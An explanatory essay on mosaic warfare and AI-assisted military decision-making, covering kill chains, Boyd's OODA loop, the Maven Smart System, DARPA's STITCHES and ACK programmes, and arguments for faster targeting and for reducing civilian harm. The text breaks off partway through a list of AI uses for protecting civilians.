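# Mosaic warfare, faster machine-assisted military decisions and their human cost

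## How military decisions are made and where machines enter

Mosaic warfare is a concept for organising armed forces as many small, cheap units, which commanders combine and recombine during a battle using AI-supported software. Officials at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, named it in 2017. It belongs to a wider school of thought, decision-centric warfare, whose followers hope to win by deciding faster and better than the enemy and confusing its commanders, rather than by destroying most of the enemy's forces. The US military already uses software to find targets and plan strikes, most visibly in its 2026 war with Iran.

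Supporters of faster military decisions say they win wars and save lives. Critics answer that, past a certain pace, the person who approves a strike no longer judges anything. Others accept the pace and want to redesign oversight to work at that speed. The argument matters most to the soldiers, analysts and commanders who have to work this way, and to the civilians who die when a decision is wrong. It is hard to follow without knowing what a military decision consists of, which is easiest to see in a single strike done mostly by hand.

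### One strike by hand

Suppose a small drone circling ahead of an American brigade films what may be a rocket launcher under some trees. A soldier of the 1st Brigade Combat Team, 82nd Airborne Division, described in War on the Rocks how that unit used to handle such footage. A junior paratrooper with limited training and less than a year's experience of the work watched the video and wrote the map coordinates in a notebook. The paratrooper then passed them on by voice in a request for fire, which went through several command posts before reaching a unit that could shoot.

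Different people are responsible for different parts of this. The paratrooper is responsible for correctly identifying the object as a launcher and for getting the coordinates right. At the command post, staff officers compare the request with what they know of friendly troops and civilians nearby, and recommend what to do. Military lawyers do much of their work beforehand. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at a US Army laboratory, describe how the lawyers review the rules of engagement, which tell a unit when and against whom it may use force. The commander, or an officer to whom the commander has delegated the decision, decides whether to strike. The artillery's fire direction centre then turns the coordinates into settings for the guns, the crew fires, and somebody looks at the drone picture again to see what the shells hit. Commanders at every level remain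 responsible for making sure that everyone under them follows the law of armed conflict.

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to strike, striking it and checking the result. The Lightning Press, a publisher of military handbooks, lists the six standard steps in *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means establishing exactly where the target is. In the "target" step, people choose a weapon and get approval, so most of the deciding happens there. The US Department of Defense (2018) uses the same steps in its joint doctrine for dynamic targeting, which covers targets that turn up too late for the planned list.

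Command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems a commander uses to direct forces, and the kill chain is one process within it. Much of the work is preparing courses of action, which are proposed plans for which units do what, when and how. Even with the launcher, the brigade could shell it now, wait for an aircraft with a smaller bomb, or keep watching to see where the crew sleeps. Once the commander has chosen, subordinates explain the plan back, first to show that they have understood the intent and later in detail, with routes, timings and risks. This takes time, and it also exposes misunderstandings.

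Tempo is the rate at which a force completes decisions and acts on them, relative to its opponent. If the launcher drives away after ten minutes and the chain takes fifteen, the strike comes too late, however carefully each step was done. The brigade tried to save time by letting observers call the firing units directly, bypassing the intermediate command posts. This shortened the chain but gave the people in the firing units more traffic to handle, because they now had to process every mission themselves.

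Decisions made by hand can also go wrong, and a fair comparison with machine-assisted targeting has to take those errors into account. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. US forces mistook the hospital for a Taliban target and failed to identify it positively before they struck. At Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003, scattered American units relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an attack aircraft fired on US Marines by mistake.

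### Boyd's loop

Much of the military interest in tempo goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who retired in 1975 and then spent years giving briefings on how wars are won. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, describes conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. In the strike above, observation is watching the video. Orientation is working out that the shape is a launcher, whose it is and what it is doing there. The decision is the commander's approval, and the action is the shelling, which changes the scene and gives everyone something new to observe.

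Boyd did want speed. In an early slide, he advised operating "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, getting inside the adversary's loop. His reason was largely psychological. An opponent who is still making sense of one move when the next arrives finds the attacker unpredictable and loses an accurate picture of the battle. A force can therefore gain as much by slowing the enemy down, for instance through deception, as by speeding itself up.

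Popular versions of Boyd's OODA loop tend to neglect orientation, the second O. INFORMS (2010), the professional society for operations research, published a piece complaining that people reduce Boyd's idea to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop", because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. He used the word for the picture of the world that a person builds from heritage, culture, past experience and unfolding events. A crew that has spent a week hunting launchers is more likely to see one in a lorry loaded with pipes. Many presentations show the loop as a circle of four arrows, but that diagram is not Boyd's. In his final sketch, from 1995, arrows run from orientation straight back to observation and straight on to action, so that people who understand a situation well can often act without stopping for an explicit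 decision.

A staff can halve the time it spends observing and acting and gain nothing if it has misunderstood what it is looking at. Boyd thought good orientation came from shared experience, a view that fits poorly with much of what later officers and engineers built in his name. People who have been through the same varied situations together form similar pictures and trust one another, so they can leave a great deal unsaid. Boyd thought this implicit understanding made a command system quick. He distrusted top-down control so much that he ended his briefing on command and control by proposing to retitle it "Appreciation and Leadership".

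### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can take over part of any step in the kill chain, and the legal and moral argument depends heavily on which step. A decision support system sorts information, proposes targets or plans, or ranks options, and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention, a capability that concerns the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to NDTV. The distinction has little to do with how sophisticated the system is. A fairly crude drone that dives on any radar signal it detects is an autonomous weapon, while a program that ranks a thousand targets and leaves the decision to an officer is decision support.

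When a human is "in the loop", the system cannot attack until somebody approves. A system with a human "on the loop" attacks without waiting for approval, but somebody watches and can stop it. Defences against incoming missiles are the usual example of a human on the loop, since a crew may have no time to approve each shot.

Neither phrase specifies how much the person understands. Diplomats and lawyers have therefore argued for "meaningful human control", which Madison and colleagues trace to two premises: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without a clear awareness of what is going on, is not exercising acceptable control. The debate developed around autonomous weapons, but the same researchers think it also applies to decision aids, because a commander's staff could end up supervising outputs they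 cannot properly assess. An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is in the loop by definition, so only evidence about behaviour can show how far that role differs in practice from watching an autonomous weapon.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known decision support system is the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI-supported platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The first product was computer-vision software that labelled objects in the footage, and early users typically fed the labels into their existing viewers. According to Lawfare, the project's team began working with several organisations on a dedicated display in 2018, and the prototype from Palantir, a data-analysis company, largely prevailed.

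The Maven Smart System shows its user a map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a single interface that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces. The version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The software draws a yellow box around a possible target in the video, and a person checks the label. The user can then select the target and compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software recommends a ranking, which the user can take or ignore before ordering the strike and watching its effect through the same feeds. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, as saying that commanders previously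 had to consult eight or nine systems to do this.

In late 2024, Palantir added large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The first was Anthropic's Claude. Palantir's demonstrations show an analyst typing a question about the battlefield and getting back information and proposed courses of action. Klare describes commanders asking for target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranking them by strategic importance, and getting new lists within minutes once damage reports came in. Computer vision, with its yellow boxes, helped analysts with the observation step of Boyd's loop. Language models also enter the orientation step when they summarize what the enemy is probably doing, and a commander who reads only the summary accepts the software's interpretation of the situation.

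The military has since replaced Claude in Maven. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Accounts differ on how quickly the military switched. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report from October, cites several people who said the military had still been using Claude the week before and that it was embedded in Maven. Officials had an interest in making the change look easy. Palantir's technology chief told an interviewer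 that the models now come from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly published ones such as Nvidia's, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

Not every American unit works this way. The brigade of the 82nd Airborne also had Maven. Its soldiers spent about 3,500 hours linking their equipment and connected some, but not most, of their sensors to Maven. They still had to correct data by hand and retype targets into the system that directs the guns. The soldier writing in War on the Rocks notes that this was one formation, and that the 25th Infantry Division has demonstrated a fully digital chain. But that division had far more technical help and worked largely in training and experiments.

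### Joining everything up

The ambition to connect all of this is older than the AI. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka argued in *Network-Centric Warfare* that military power was shifting from individual ships and aircraft to the network that links them. In their view, forces that shared one picture of the battle could coordinate among themselves and act sooner than an enemy whose units each saw only their own part.

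The Pentagon's current version, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), aims to link the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the US services and their allies. According to CSIS, it is a collection of connected capabilities rather than a single product, though the Pentagon has made Maven a core part of it. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the effort and no way to track progress towards concrete goals.

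Mosaic warfare comes out of the same line of thinking. Iran's "mosaic defence" has a different origin, though news coverage of the 2026 war made the two easy to confuse. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the elite branch of Iran's armed forces, announced that doctrine in 2005 under the supervision of Mohammad Ali Jafari. It led to a structure of 31 separate commands, which The Soufan Center (2026) describes as able to launch an insurgency if Iran were invaded. CAPSS (2026), an Indian institute for strategic studies, dates the reorganisation to 2007 or 2008 onwards. Iran's planners expected to lose leaders, infrastructure and perhaps all central control, and wanted the provinces to keep fighting. Foreign minister Seyed Abbas Araghchi invoked the doctrine on 1 March 2026, in a post that To Vima reproduced, to argue that bombing the capital would not affect Iran's ability to wage war. The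 American concept relies on software and data links to recombine units during a battle, whereas the Iranian one prepares units to fight after losing contact with the centre.

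## How mosaic warfare is meant to work

Thomas Burns and Dan Patt coined the term "mosaic warfare" as director and deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, and presented the idea in August 2017. According to DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017), the office thought that stealth aircraft, advanced satellites and precision weapons no longer gave the United States the edge they once had, because other countries could get comparable technology, much of it on the open market. New American systems also took so long to develop that their electronics could be obsolete on delivery. Burns and Patt hoped to regain an advantage by confronting enemies with more complexity than their commanders could handle.

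Magnuson (2018), in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*, quotes Burns comparing existing weapons to the pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. Each piece fits one place in one picture, and no other piece fits there. Mosaic tiles are simpler, and the same set can make many pictures. In a ground battle, a drone or robot might go ahead of the main force, spot a tank and pass its coordinates to a launcher in the rear. Burns said this sounded easy but the Army could not yet do it, because it had no such vehicles to send forward and its equipment could not exchange that kind of information.

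Engineers had tried something similar late in the Cold War with the Assault Breaker programme, which linked airborne sensors to missiles in the hope of stopping a large Soviet army without nuclear weapons. Joining one system to another took years of engineering, and Patt called the result "very brittle".

DARPA paid for the two studies that developed the metaphor into a design, and Patt co-wrote one of them, so the fullest descriptions of mosaic warfare come from people with a stake in it. Deptula, Penney and colleagues (2019) wrote *Restoring America's Military Competitiveness* for the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank. They argued that China planned to blind American commanders by attacking their data links and command posts, and that relying on a few superb ships and aircraft made this easy, since each loss would do great damage. They wanted many small units, each of little importance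 on its own, and compared them to LEGO bricks. The study suggested that the Air Force might be the best service to lead the work. Breaking Defense noted in *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare* that the institute exists partly to promote air power.

The more detailed study is *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. It treats mosaic warfare as one way of practising decision-centric warfare and describes both the force and how to command it.

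### Splitting up ships and aircraft

A modern fighter carries its own radar, computers and missiles, and a pilot who decides when to fire, so a single aircraft contains a complete kill chain. Combining all of this makes the aircraft expensive and slow to update. The F-22 fighter took about 30 years to develop. Clark and colleagues note that in that time, Soviet and then Russian forces fielded six generations of the air defences it would have to get past.

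They propose to split some of these ships, aircraft and ground formations into cheaper units with only one or two functions each. A frigate and several uncrewed boats could replace a group of three destroyers. A single fighter could direct missiles fired from a distance and a group of drones, some carrying sensors and others jamming equipment. Fitting a new sensor to a simple drone requires far less redesign than fitting it to an F-22.

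Clark and colleagues describe four stages in the development of the kill chain. In the oldest, self-contained arrangement, a destroyer finds a target with its own radar, its captain decides, and it fires its own missile. It has no outside link for an enemy to jam. In a "system of systems", engineers arrange in advance for a particular aircraft's radar to guide a particular ship's missiles. The ship can now hit things it cannot see, but only through that arrangement. A kill web connects many sensors, decision-makers and weapons, so planners can choose a combination to suit each mission before it starts. In a mosaic force, commanders can also change the combination during the mission. A drone that took off as a scout might become a decoy or a radio relay an hour later.

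This flexibility is meant to spoil the enemy's preparations. If an enemy has bought ballistic missiles to sink aircraft carriers, the Americans could keep the carriers out of range and attack with drones and with missiles fired from submarines and uncrewed boats. Clark and colleagues tie the idea to Boyd's OODA loop. They assume that commercial satellites and cheap sensors will let each side observe almost everything the other does, so they aim to disrupt the enemy's orientation rather than its observation. An enemy officer can see a drone but cannot tell whether it is scouting, jamming or acting as bait.

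Commanders can also take more risks with cheap units. A commander might send an uncrewed boat on a feint that will probably sink it, but wouldn't send a destroyer. Burns went further and told Magnuson that a force with enough expendable machines could fight in the open, where troops would ordinarily die. This is the most direct benefit to the people serving in such a force, though the force would still include crews and ground troops.

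None of the designers wanted to scrap the existing force. Deptula and colleagues listed keeping it as a prerequisite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mosaic Warfare*, a short version of their argument, describes F-35 fighters working closely with single-function aircraft. For its wargames, CSBA set aside a tenth of the Pentagon's projected procurement spending up to 2035. After allowing for support equipment and existing programmes that would be hard to cut, it spent about $100 billion of this on mosaic units.

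### From task order to plan

Commanders would also have to plan differently. A staff that can assign three destroyers by hand would struggle to track sixty small units, each able to join up with any of the others. Clark and colleagues therefore propose giving that work to software, an arrangement they call "human command and machine control".

Suppose a commander wants to knock out a mobile missile launcher on an enemy-held island before dawn. The commander writes a task order that specifies the job, place, deadline, priority and acceptable risk. The order might allow the loss of drones but not of a crewed ship. The commander also enters an estimate of the enemy's strength. The software lists the units it can currently reach, and the commander decides which of them to make available.

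The software then runs a kind of auction. It sends the task to the available units and collects bids, which consist of data on each unit's distance, speed, condition, capabilities and likelihood of success. The more a unit could contribute to a working kill chain, the better its bid. For example, one drone might have an infrared camera and plenty of fuel but be 200 kilometres away, while another is close by but has a faulty camera. An uncrewed boat might have missiles within range but be unable to see the target. Clark and colleagues compare the process to a ride-sharing app, which assigns a trip to a driver who has a suitable car and can reach the passenger quickly.

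The software takes the tasks in order of priority, joins the best bidders into kill chains and simulates how they would fare. It offers the commander one or more courses of action, each setting out the units, tactics and movements for every task. In the simplified version that CSBA built for its wargames, players received three courses of action, each with a single score combining the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well it met the task order.

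The commander picks one of the three options, or changes the task order and runs the software again. Players in the wargames who disliked all three could not put together a plan of their own, because the designers wanted to keep them from falling back on habitual tactics that an enemy could predict. Rerunning the software takes time, and Clark and colleagues concede that this could cancel out some of the speed the system gains.

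After the commander chooses, human staff send out the orders, though the designers expect software to take over this step later. Units report back when they finish, when they find they cannot finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy ship.

People therefore decide what to attempt and how much to risk, and the machine works out who does it and how. Clark and colleagues rule out a system that would set its own tasks and approve its own plans. Their system is decision support by the usual definition, since nothing happens until a person approves. But one approval covers every task in the plan, whereas the brigade commander who shells a rocket launcher approves a single target. The designers also expect commanders to scrutinise each recommendation before issuing orders at first, then to check less and accept proposals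 more readily as the software builds up a record of success.

How far they should accept it depends on how good the forecasts are. A detailed physical simulation of a battle may take minutes to run, which is too slow for a decision needed in seconds. Clark and colleagues therefore want machine-learning models, which estimate a plan's chances by comparing it with past operations and exercises. These models need data, and there is very little on jamming a modern enemy's radar. Some of what exists comes from simulated radars. Face-recognition programs, by contrast, can be trained on plenty of labelled photographs, and a ride-sharing company can learn from a vast number of trips completed in peaceful conditions.

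It is also hard to trace a machine-learning model's prediction back to the data behind it. The designers propose to address this by having the software explain each plan, for instance with a diagram of the movements, kill chains and communications it needs. Such a diagram would help a commander understand the plan, but it would not show whether the model's prediction that the plan will work was well founded. This matters most for unfamiliar plans, which are supposed to be one of the system's strengths. The software can examine combinations that no human staff would think of and that an enemy may not expect, but the commander's experience is a poor guide to whether those combinations are any good.

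### Command follows the radio links

An army normally decides who commands whom and then builds a communications network to match. Clark and colleagues propose the reverse. Under "context-centric C3" (command, control and communications), officers command whichever forces they can currently reach.

The reason is jamming. Clark and colleagues contrast their approach with network-centric warfare, which they describe as relying on a senior commander who can see a theatre of war and talk to everyone in it. That description is slightly unfair to Cebrowski and Garstka, who expected forces with a shared picture to coordinate among themselves, but jamming is a problem for any scheme that needs a dependable network. China and Russia have both worked on ways to cut such links. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet quoted by ExecutiveGov, said that "windows of communication will open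 and close rapidly" at times the commander does not control.

In a mosaic force, each unit needs to reach only one other unit, which relays its messages onward. If jamming splits the network, the software splits the force to match. Say a commander has sixty units and loses contact with twenty of them. An officer who can still talk to those twenty takes them over, along with a set of related tasks. The software tries to keep related tasks under one officer because commanders who cannot talk to each other may pursue conflicting plans. It also limits how many units each officer manages and leaves out those that are too hard to reach. The separate groups exchange data whenever they can. In between, they use their own sensors and computer models to predict what the others are doing. Those predictions can be wrong about where friendly forces are, as people were at Nasiriyah, where an American aircraft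 fired on Marines.

This arrangement puts junior officers in charge of forces that would once have come with a planning staff. American doctrine already expects subordinates to act on their own initiative when they lose contact with headquarters, a principle known as mission command. Clark and colleagues think mission command would fail in this kind of force because a junior officer without a staff might make poor decisions or fall back on textbook tactics that the enemy also knows. They propose giving the officer software that does the staff's planning.

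But besides drawing up plans, staffs check a strike against what they know of civilians and friendly troops nearby, and a lieutenant who has lost contact with headquarters has to do without that check. Some of the staff's knowledge could go into the software as limits on what it may propose. The lieutenant would still have to notice anything those limits missed, while commanding more units than lieutenants do now.

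Boyd would have liked the decentralisation but perhaps not the method, given the weight he put on shared experience. In a mosaic force, software may pair an officer with units that officer has never worked with, then with other unfamiliar units an hour later. Clark and colleagues therefore want training to pay more attention to writing good task orders and adapting under stress. They also expect the military to need more capable recruits, although it already has trouble finding enough, and they leave the cost to later research.

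### Counting kill chains

Clark and colleagues measure how confusing a force might look to an enemy with a "complexity score". They count the different ways in which the sensors, control nodes and weapons in a force could combine into a kill chain, and take the natural logarithm of that number. A control node here is anything that can make the decision to fire, such as a crewed aircraft or a command post. If every part can connect to every other, then

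score = ln (sensors × control nodes × weapons).

Three self-contained ships offer three chains, because each ship can use only its own radar, captain and missiles. Their score is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A force with 6 sensors, 4 control nodes and 8 weapons that all connect offers 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 chains and scores about 5.3. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, and each doubling of the number of chains adds about 0.7 to the score.

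| Force | Possible kill chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three self-contained ships | 3 | 1.1 |
| The same three ships, able to share radars, decisions and missiles | 27 | 3.3 |
| 6 sensors, 4 control nodes and 8 weapons, with half of the links working | 48 | 3.9 |
| The same force with every link working | 192 | 5.3 |

In this example, linking the three ships, without any drones, accounts for slightly more than half of the rise from 1.1 to 5.3. The extra units account for the rest and also make losses less damaging. Sinking one of three self-contained ships removes a third of the chains, while shooting down one of the six sensors removes a sixth, leaving 160 of 192. There are only four control nodes, fewer than the sensors, and no chains remain if all four are lost.

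The score is a flawed measure of confusion because it counts every possible chain, including ones that no sensible commander would use. Instead of working through all 192 possibilities, an enemy can jam the links that most of them share, as Deptula and colleagues expect China to do. Mosaic forces scored far higher than traditional ones in CSBA's wargames, but the enemy followed a script, so the games could not show whether complexity slows an enemy down.

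### The software DARPA built

DARPA already had several programmes under way that could supply parts of mosaic warfare when it announced the concept. CASCADE dealt with how to compose a force from old and new systems, and SoSITE dealt with how to get those systems to work together. Distributed Battle Management and RSPACE covered planning and control in battle. C2E and DyNAMO were meant to keep communications working under attack.

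The best known product is STITCHES, which Breaking Defense describes as part of SoSITE. The Pentagon usually gets two systems to exchange data by making both follow a common standard. Patt objected that standards take a long time to agree, cost a lot and involve compromise, and that someone always has a good idea later that does not fit. STITCHES automatically writes software that sits between two systems and converts the messages of one into a form the other can use, without a common standard, new hardware or changes to either system. According to Defense Daily, Preston Dunlap, then the Air Force's chief architect, compared it to Google Translate, except that STITCHES has to work out each translation only once.

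A second program, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK), comes closest to the planning software in the CSBA design. The Air Force tried both programs in a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries from 31 August to 4 September 2020. In the scenario, an air commander had to stop incoming cruise missiles. According to DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020), ACK analysed thousands of options, drawing on equipment from different services, and recommended which units to use and how to direct them. Once the commander had chosen, ACK sent the plan to the fire control system, which used automated messages to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles. STITCHES handled communication between the machines. The announcement gives no figures for the speed or quality of the recommendations, or for how a human staff would have done with the same problem.

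These tools need people to run them. Timothy Grayson, who succeeded Burns at DARPA, told an industry conference that the services would need a "combat support Geek Squad", Federal News Network reported. While pilots planned the next day's battle, technicians in a back room would use STITCHES to connect the equipment the pilots had picked, then load the resulting files onto the aircraft. Grayson said no such units existed. The force would therefore need new jobs as well as the new machines its supporters often emphasize. A mistake in one of the technicians' files could break a kill chain mid-mission.

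### What the designers admit

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the systems mosaic warfare needs did not exist when they wrote. For their wargames, they assumed that engineers would solve the problems of logistics, communications, planning software and autonomous vehicles.

Logistics may be the hardest of these. A destroyer carries its own fuel, food, spare parts and repair crew, whereas a small uncrewed boat carries little fuel and has no crew to repair it. Larger ships and aircraft would have to bring many of the small units to the fight, or the military would have to store them nearby beforehand. They would then be scattered over a wide area, and each would need supplies unless the commander was willing to abandon it. CSBA's scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so the larger ships and troop formations could mostly rely on the supplies they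 carried. For longer wars, CSBA mentions placing stores in advance, using software to predict demand and schedule deliveries, foraging, and 3D printing, and it calls for more research.

They also think mosaic forces are unsuitable for many military tasks. Counterinsurgency, training and disaster relief need people on the spot, and guarding a sea lane for months needs ships with endurance. Familiar formations can reassure allies in a way that an unpredictable swarm cannot, and an adversary might misread the swarm as preparation for an attack. In a later essay, *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, Clark added that a government fighting for its survival would probably turn to attrition, where the toughness and firepower of individual units could matter as much as good decisions.

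Deptula and colleagues wrote that before anyone could field a mosaic force, the Pentagon would need ways to test and verify its AI, protect that AI against deception, and pass information automatically between networks with different levels of secrecy. Nobody could trust the software's recommendations without all three.

### What became of it by 2026

STITCHES moved furthest into use. DARPA began handing it over to the Air Force at a demonstration in July 2021, according to Andersen Air Force Base's *DAF completes Architecture Demonstration and Evaluation 5*, and Defense Daily reported that it would become an Air Force programme and a fielded system. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, an electronic warfare unit, adopted it and used it in a flight test that Air Combat Command called successful. In a small start towards Grayson's Geek Squad, the wing also trained its first five people to work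 with STITCHES, AFCEA reported.

Adopting the whole concept was harder. Predd, Schmid and colleagues (2021), at the RAND Corporation, used policy games to examine whether the Pentagon's rules for requirements, budgeting and buying could produce a mosaic force, and considered the vision unusually difficult to hand over to the military services. The Pentagon normally buys a system to fill a specific gap. That kind of requirement is hard to write for a drone that may scout one day and jam radars the next, in combinations that nobody has thought of yet.

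At the end of 2021, Clark found that the services were already moving towards smaller and more scattered units, but that their work on command had focused mostly on connecting forces. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which the Pentagon now calls CJADC2, would let commanders talk to more units but wouldn't help them decide what to do with those units. Staffs would still plan by hand, and when short of time they would fall back on familiar tactics. Clark also thought it impractical to connect everything all the time, and saw more promise in making good use of whichever units a commander could reach.

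"Mosaic warfare" has not become the official name. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a 2026 article from the US Army War College, discusses the American approach as multidomain operations and joint all-domain command and control, both of which assume that American forces will make better decisions than their enemies. The press has come to apply the phrase to Iran. Deccan Chronicle's *What Is Mosaic Warfare*, from the 2026 war, treats DARPA's concept and Iran's "mosaic defence" as one strategy.

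American plans did come to include cheap units, though not under the name of mosaic warfare. In February 2026 the Pentagon chose 25 companies to compete in the first phase of its Drone Dominance Program, which aims to field hundreds of thousands of low-cost attack drones that fly one way and explode by 2027, according to a news digest from the Naval Postgraduate School (2026). These drones would give a commander the numbers that Burns wanted, but buying them in bulk does not make them tiles that can switch between jobs or combine with any other unit.

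Grayson hoped that within about five years of the 2020 demonstration, commanders near the front would be assembling their own combinations of systems for each mission. He thought it might take ten years for the Pentagon to buy large numbers of small units designed for the purpose. The first five years have passed, and the 82nd Airborne's brigade was still retyping targets by hand.

The Maven Smart System ranks weapons and proposes courses of action, which is part of what Clark and colleagues wanted from machine control. But its user picks a target and then looks for a weapon to hit it with. In the CSBA design, the software would also divide the force among officers according to who can still communicate with whom, and reassemble it during the fighting.

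## The case for deciding faster

The case for faster decisions applies even if nobody builds a mosaic force. Supporters make much the same arguments for Maven, which American staffs already use, and for similar systems in Europe. They start from the view that slow decisions also lead to deaths, because a rocket launcher that escapes today can fire on somebody tomorrow.

### Targets that move

Suppose a drone spots a launcher as it drives into a clearing, where it will fire and leave after 15 minutes. If the kill chain takes 20 minutes, the shells land 5 minutes after the crew has gone. If it takes 5 minutes, the launcher is still there and the commander has 10 minutes to spare. The commander could use some of that time to check the target again or wait for a farm lorry to pass.

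A drone will often notice the launcher later than that. If it is equally likely to do so at any point in the 15 minutes, a chain that takes t minutes succeeds with probability (15 − t)/15, provided t is less than 15. Cutting the chain from 40 minutes to 20 achieves nothing, because both are too slow, but cutting it from 10 to 5 doubles the chance of success from one third to two thirds. Later detection also reduces the spare time. When a five-minute chain succeeds, it leaves an average of 5 minutes for a second look, instead of the 10 available if the drone notices the launcher immediately.

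By this reasoning, speed matters a lot against launchers and very little against a bridge. The British Army says more generally, in describing ASGARD, its network for connecting sensors to weapons, that soldiers will have more effect on the enemy if they can find, decide on and attack targets faster and from further away. A senior officer told Janes and other media that this process might once have taken hours or even days, and now took seconds or minutes.

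Plans can also come too late. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) expect that staffs will need to plan much faster to exploit "brief windows of opportunity", such as a gap in the enemy's line that closes within the hour. They present this as an assumption about future wars rather than a finding, and most of them work for the US Army.

### More reports than a staff can read

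A chain can also be slow because reports have to wait their turn. If drones and other sensors report 30 possible targets an hour and the staff can check only 20, then after six hours 60 reports are waiting, and a new one will take three hours to reach the front. Each check still takes three minutes, but by the time the staff get to a report of a launcher, the launcher has left. The staff could check the most urgent reports first, but someone would have to read them all to find those. Supporters want software to do that sorting.

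Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that headquarters already receive too much information. They cite research showing that extra information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Command posts make meaningful use of only a small part of their data, while staff officers spend hours reconciling spreadsheets by hand. Matei and Reed want software to condense reports from the field and give each level of command only what it needs. A captain at the front might get one alert about an armoured column, while analysts at headquarters study the wider pattern.

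According to publicly reported figures, Maven cut the time needed to turn satellite images into strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. Ukraine's DELTA system looks for enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, more than any staff could watch. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), relaying a Financial Times story, reports that Maven lets 20 to 50 soldiers do analysis that previously took hundreds or even thousands. These figures show savings in time and labour but not how many of the recommendations were right.

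Small units have less data than larger ones, but also less help. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army Cyber Institute prototype for leaders who may have only a few hours to plan an attack and no staff to help. The software is meant to rehearse the leader's plan in a simulation of the actual terrain, and eventually to suggest better plans. It runs on a $4,000 to $5,000 computer, so a unit would not need to connect to a distant data centre. In early tests, a simulated squad followed a route drawn on the leader's map. Corbett has not yet studied whether the tool saves leaders time or mental effort.

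### Smaller headquarters

Large headquarters need a lot of equipment and give off many radio signals, which makes them easy to find. An article in War on the Rocks on AI in military staffs argues that machines could take over much of the work of collecting data, preparing briefings and updating estimates. A smaller staff could then split up, hide and move more easily. Army planners are already redesigning command posts with these aims, after watching Ukrainian forces try to survive drones and long-range fire.

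This argument offers the most direct benefit to military personnel, since a smaller headquarters may be harder to hit and fewer people would have to work in a place the enemy badly wants to attack. The article proposes the deepest cuts among people who produce information and would mostly spare the experienced officers who question it and answer for the result. It also warns against cutting too far. Staffs survive the loss of a section chief or a network partly because several people know the same work. A small staff may not survive such a loss, and one that has stopped planning by hand may be helpless when the software fails. An enemy could also feed it decoys and false signals, and fewer people would be there to notice.

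The British Army has tried another way of protecting a headquarters. In a May 2026 exercise, it directed units in Estonia from a headquarters in a London Underground station, as General Roly Walker, the head of the army, told a conference the following month. UNIAN's *Танк против лошади*, a Ukrainian news report on the speech, puts the headquarters' data load at about 10 terabytes a day. Distance and concrete protect such a staff well, but its orders still have to reach Estonia through links an enemy can attack.

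### Fewer mistakes about civilians

Supporters also argue that better and faster information can save civilians. Some of the best evidence comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a US government-funded research centre that has long studied how military operations harm civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. CNA's 2023 summary, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, identifies 12 pathways to harm.

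The US military had assumed that civilians in Afghanistan died because they were close to a genuine target. In about half the incidents, the civilians were the target, because soldiers had mistaken them for fighters. A more accurate bomb does not help with that. Lewis and Ilachinski propose four uses of AI as a starting point:

- Spotting passers-by. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike and miss people walking into the area. Software could keep watching the surroundings and raise an alert.
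- Noticing changes. A staff may estimate the danger to civilians from images taken days or weeks before the attack. Software could compare them with new ones and point out, for instance, extra cars beside a house.
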